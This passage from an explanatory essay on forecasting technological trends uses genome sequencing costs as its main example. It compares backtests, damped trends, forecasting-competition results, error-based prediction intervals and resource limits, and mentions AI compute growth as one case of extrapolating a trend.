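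The forecast also depends on the month chosen as the cut-off. Moving the last cut-off back from October to April 2015, before the second drop, raises the four-year forecast from $200 to $1,061. The cost in May 2019 was about $600, so the earlier cut-off makes the forecast too high instead of too low.

A forecaster who tested only October 2008 would have been misled. The four-year trend from that date predicted a cost of $6,334 for October 2012, and the actual cost was $6,618. The error was below 5% only because the cost first fell much faster than the trend and then almost stopped falling.

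Repeating the test every autumn from 2007 to 2017 gives eleven forecasts. The median error was a factor of 5.0 for the four-year trend, 4.9 for assuming no change, and 6.7 for the trend since 2001. So over a period when the cost fell more than 10,000-fold, extending the recent trend was typically no more accurate than assuming the cost would stop falling at once. The largest error, however, came from the no-change forecast made in 2007, which was more than 900 times too high.

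These forecasts share much of their data, so they amount to far fewer than eleven independent tests, but they still show that the recent halving time had little predictive value. A forecast for any series is worth comparing with a forecast of no change, which is easy to make and hard to beat. About a third of the models in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub did no better than a similar baseline.

### Fit several curves, including one that slows

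Since different curves can fit the same data about equally well, the differences between their forecasts are part of the result. One useful alternative to an exponential is a damped trend, which assumes that growth gradually slows without requiring an estimate of the ceiling. Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie proposed the standard version in 1985. The forecast h periods ahead is

y + b(φ + φ² + … + φ^h)

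where y is the latest value, b is the latest change per period and φ is a number between 0 and 1. If φ is 0.8, the next change is 80% as large as the last, the one after that is 64% as large, and so on. With φ equal to 1, the formula gives a straight line, and with φ equal to 0 it gives no change. For a quantity that grows or falls exponentially, y should be the logarithm of the quantity, so that the formula damps the percentage growth.

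| Method, using data up to January 2012 | Forecast for January 2016 |
|---|---|
| Average pace since January 2008 | $19 |
| Average pace since September 2001 | $199 |
| Average pace since January 2010 | $206 |
| Pace of the last year, damped with φ = 0.8 | $712 |
| Pace of the last year, damped with φ = 0.6 | $2,060 |
| No change | $7,666 |
| Actual cost | About $1,200 |

The highest forecast is 400 times the lowest, and the two damped ones came closest. Across the eleven cut-off dates, damping the four-year trend with a φ of 0.8 reduced the median error from a factor of 5.0 to 1.9, and a φ of 0.9 reduced it to 2.8. However, damping made the forecast from 2007 worse, because the cost was about to fall faster.

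### What the forecasting competitions found

The evidence for damped trends goes well beyond sequencing. Gardner and McKenzie tested their method on 1,001 series and found that it was more accurate than a straight trend, especially for forecasts further ahead. The series came from the first of the M competitions, in which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues compare methods on data that the forecasters have not seen. The next table gives average errors from two later competitions. Each error is the difference between the forecast and the outcome, as a percentage of the average of the forecast and the outcome.

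| Competition and series | No change | Straight trend | Damped trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3 (2000), all 3,003 series | 15.5% | 14.6% | 13.6% |
| M3, yearly series only | 17.9% | 19.3% | 17.2% |
| M4 (2018), all 100,000 series | 13.6% | 13.8% | 12.7% |
| M4, yearly series only | 16.3% | 16.4% | 15.2% |

The damped trend had the lowest error of the three in every row. The straight trend had a higher error than the no-change forecast in three of the four rows, most clearly on the yearly M3 series. The gains from damping are modest, but they are based on far more data than any study of technology has used.

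These results only partly apply to long technological trends. Most of the series in the competitions came from business, economics and demography, and the yearly forecasts went at most six years ahead. A quantity that grows by 3% a year increases by less than a fifth in that time, while a technological forecast may cover five or ten doublings. The straight-line trend used in the competitions also adds a constant amount each period, not a constant percentage, so the competitions did not test exponential extrapolation directly.

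Damping also implicitly imposes a ceiling, which comes from φ and not from the technology. The sum φ + φ² + … never exceeds φ/(1 − φ), which is 9 when φ is 0.9 and 4 when φ is 0.8. With a φ of 0.9, a quantity that has been doubling every year would therefore double at most nine more times, however long the forecast.

A damped trend would have badly underestimated transistor counts in processors. A forecast starting from the Pentium 4 in 2000, with a damping factor φ of 0.9 per year, would have put every later processor below about a billion transistors. Nvidia's Blackwell has about 200 times as many.

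Farmer and Lafond's backtest is more relevant here because it covers technologies. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead, which suggests that little or no damping is the better default over that period for costs already known to be improving. A forecasting manual hosted by Gardner's university treats long-range forecasts as a separate problem. Its chapter *Growth Models* recommends growth curves for long-term extrapolation "based on alternative assumptions about the future". A damped trend is therefore worth including in the comparison, particularly after a sudden burst of progress, but not as a replacement for the other curves.

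### Take the interval from past errors

An exponential can fit past data closely and still give a prediction interval that is much too narrow. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the quarterly costs from January 2008 to January 2012 has an R² of 0.95. The standard formula gives a forecast of $17 for January 2016, with a 95% prediction interval from about $4 to $67. The actual cost was about 18 times the upper end of that interval.

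The formula measures only how far the costs strayed from the line during those four years. It assumes that the line will continue and that each quarter's deviation is independent of the last, but neither assumption held in the data.

The errors in past forecasts reflect changes of pace. In January 2012, a forecaster could have checked the forecasts made with the four-year rule in the autumns of 2005, 2006 and 2007, which were 28, 61 and 164 times too high. Although all three were too high, there was no reason to expect sequencing always to be cheaper than forecast. Allowing for an error of 164 times in either direction gives a range from about 12 cents to $3,100, which includes the actual cost.

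Such a range is too wide for planning a budget, but it correctly shows that the trend could not support a plan that depended on $19 genomes. Three overlapping errors are too few to assign the range a definite probability. When a record is this short, Farmer and Lafond's error formula, which is based on data from many technologies, gives a useful second estimate.

### Ask what must grow, and for how long it can

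None of these checks can detect a limit that has not yet affected the data. To find such a limit, the forecaster has to ask what the growth uses up. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price did this in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). The number of scientists had grown by about five powers of ten in three centuries, doubling every 10 to 15 years. Price pointed out that it could not grow by another two powers of ten, because there would then be more scientists than people.

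The check is simple to calculate:

time left = doubling time × log₂(limit ÷ present level)

A hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings, so Price's exponential had at most 66 to 100 years left. This is only an upper bound, because limited schooling, limited budgets and people's interest in other work would slow growth in the number of scientists long before everyone had become one.

A poor estimate of the limit matters much more for a slow trend than for a fast one. An error of a factor of ten moves the latest date by which growth must slow by 50 years for a quantity that doubles every 15 years, but by less than a year for AI training compute at its 2018 pace. Price therefore could not determine from his argument whether growth would slow in the 1970s or the 2050s.

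When a cost is falling, the forecaster can ask which parts of it will not fall, and how much people would have to buy at the lower price to keep the industry busy. NHGRI's estimate includes labour, chemicals, electricity and equipment, which still cost money however fast the machines are. The estimate also depends on volume. The laboratories had a combined budget of about $86 million in 2012, according to figures from Wetterstrand and LoTempio. At $19 each, that would pay for about 4.5 million genomes a year. In 2011, the laboratories produced enough data for roughly 3,900.

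They would have needed more than a thousand times as many samples. Even the large disease studies that began a few years later chose their subjects partly by where tens or hundreds of thousands of samples were available. Other customers might have supplied the volume, so a $19 genome may still have been possible by 2016. But the volume would also have had to grow very quickly, and a forecaster could have investigated whether that was likely.

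### Decide in advance what would count against it

A forecast for a distant date is more useful if it also implies something about the near future. In January 2012, the four-year trend implied a cost of about $3,600 by July and $1,700 by January 2013. The forecaster could have committed in writing to abandon the trend if the cost in January 2013 was above $3,400, twice the predicted value.

The actual costs were $5,985 in July and $5,671 the following January, so the forecast would have failed the test three years before its target date. Without a threshold set beforehand, a forecaster could easily explain such a year as a temporary delay. Looser thresholds take longer to reject a bad forecast, but stricter ones reject good forecasts because of ordinary noise, so past one-year errors are again the best guide for setting them.

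The forecaster should also say who will measure the outcome. NHGRI's figures end in May 2022, and the copy at Our World in Data still ended there in August 2026. Anyone who used the series in 2020 to forecast sequencing costs in 2026 now has no official figure to check against. Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that a single series will replace it, because machines now differ too much in the length and accuracy of their reads. The forecaster can avoid this problem by naming a second source, such as the list price of a specified sequencing service.

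### How much trust does a trend deserve by default?

A forecaster who takes these checks seriously may become too quick to predict a slowdown. Scott Alexander warns against this in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* and puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that AI capabilities will never reach some alarming level. He argues that they should either model what drives progress, including data-centre growth and better algorithms, or accept Lindy's law as the default.

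Forecasters have often predicted a slowdown too early, as the projections for solar power and the logistic curve for METR's data show. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* recounts that, on the day the preprint with the logistic curve appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that stayed on the exponential trend. It calls the habit of underestimating AI progress "exponential blindness". New models can refute a particular ceiling, but not the claim that growth will eventually level off.

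People also predict bends too early because they can see the obstacles facing the current method, while the methods that will get around them may not exist yet. A specialist who studied the older sequencing machines in 2007 could have described their limits accurately and still failed to predict a 20-fold fall in cost over the next twelve months.

But the same series shows that this reason is not enough on its own, because a new method may arrive late or bring only a small improvement. From October 2011 to April 2015 the cost did not halve, and after the drop in 2015 it stayed above $1,000 for most of the next three years. People who expect successive S-curves to add up to an exponential need evidence about how long the flat stretches between them last.

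Under Lindy's law, a four-year-old trend has only an even chance of lasting another four years. In January 2012, the rule would have implied about a 50% chance that the pace of the previous four years would change before 2016. A forecaster using the rule can treat $19 as one possible outcome, but has no basis for treating it as the expected cost.

Farmer and Lafond's backtest is better evidence of how much to trust a trend than hand-picked examples are, because it tests one forecasting rule on many technologies, although they kept only technologies that had improved. It supports extending a steady trend for about as long as it has already been recorded, with a wide interval, when the forecaster knows of no nearby limit.

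A specific limit should take precedence over the fitted trend once the forecast comes close to it. If a forecast needs five more doublings, a limit that allows twenty is no reason to predict a slowdown, but if the limit allows only three, the forecast is wrong however well the curve fits. Logistic growth slows well before the ceiling, so a forecaster who expects it should start lowering the growth rate about two doublings before the limit. In 2012, no known physical limit ruled out a much cheaper genome, and the best evidence against the $19 forecast was that the annual fall in cost had already slowed from 13-fold to less than threefold.
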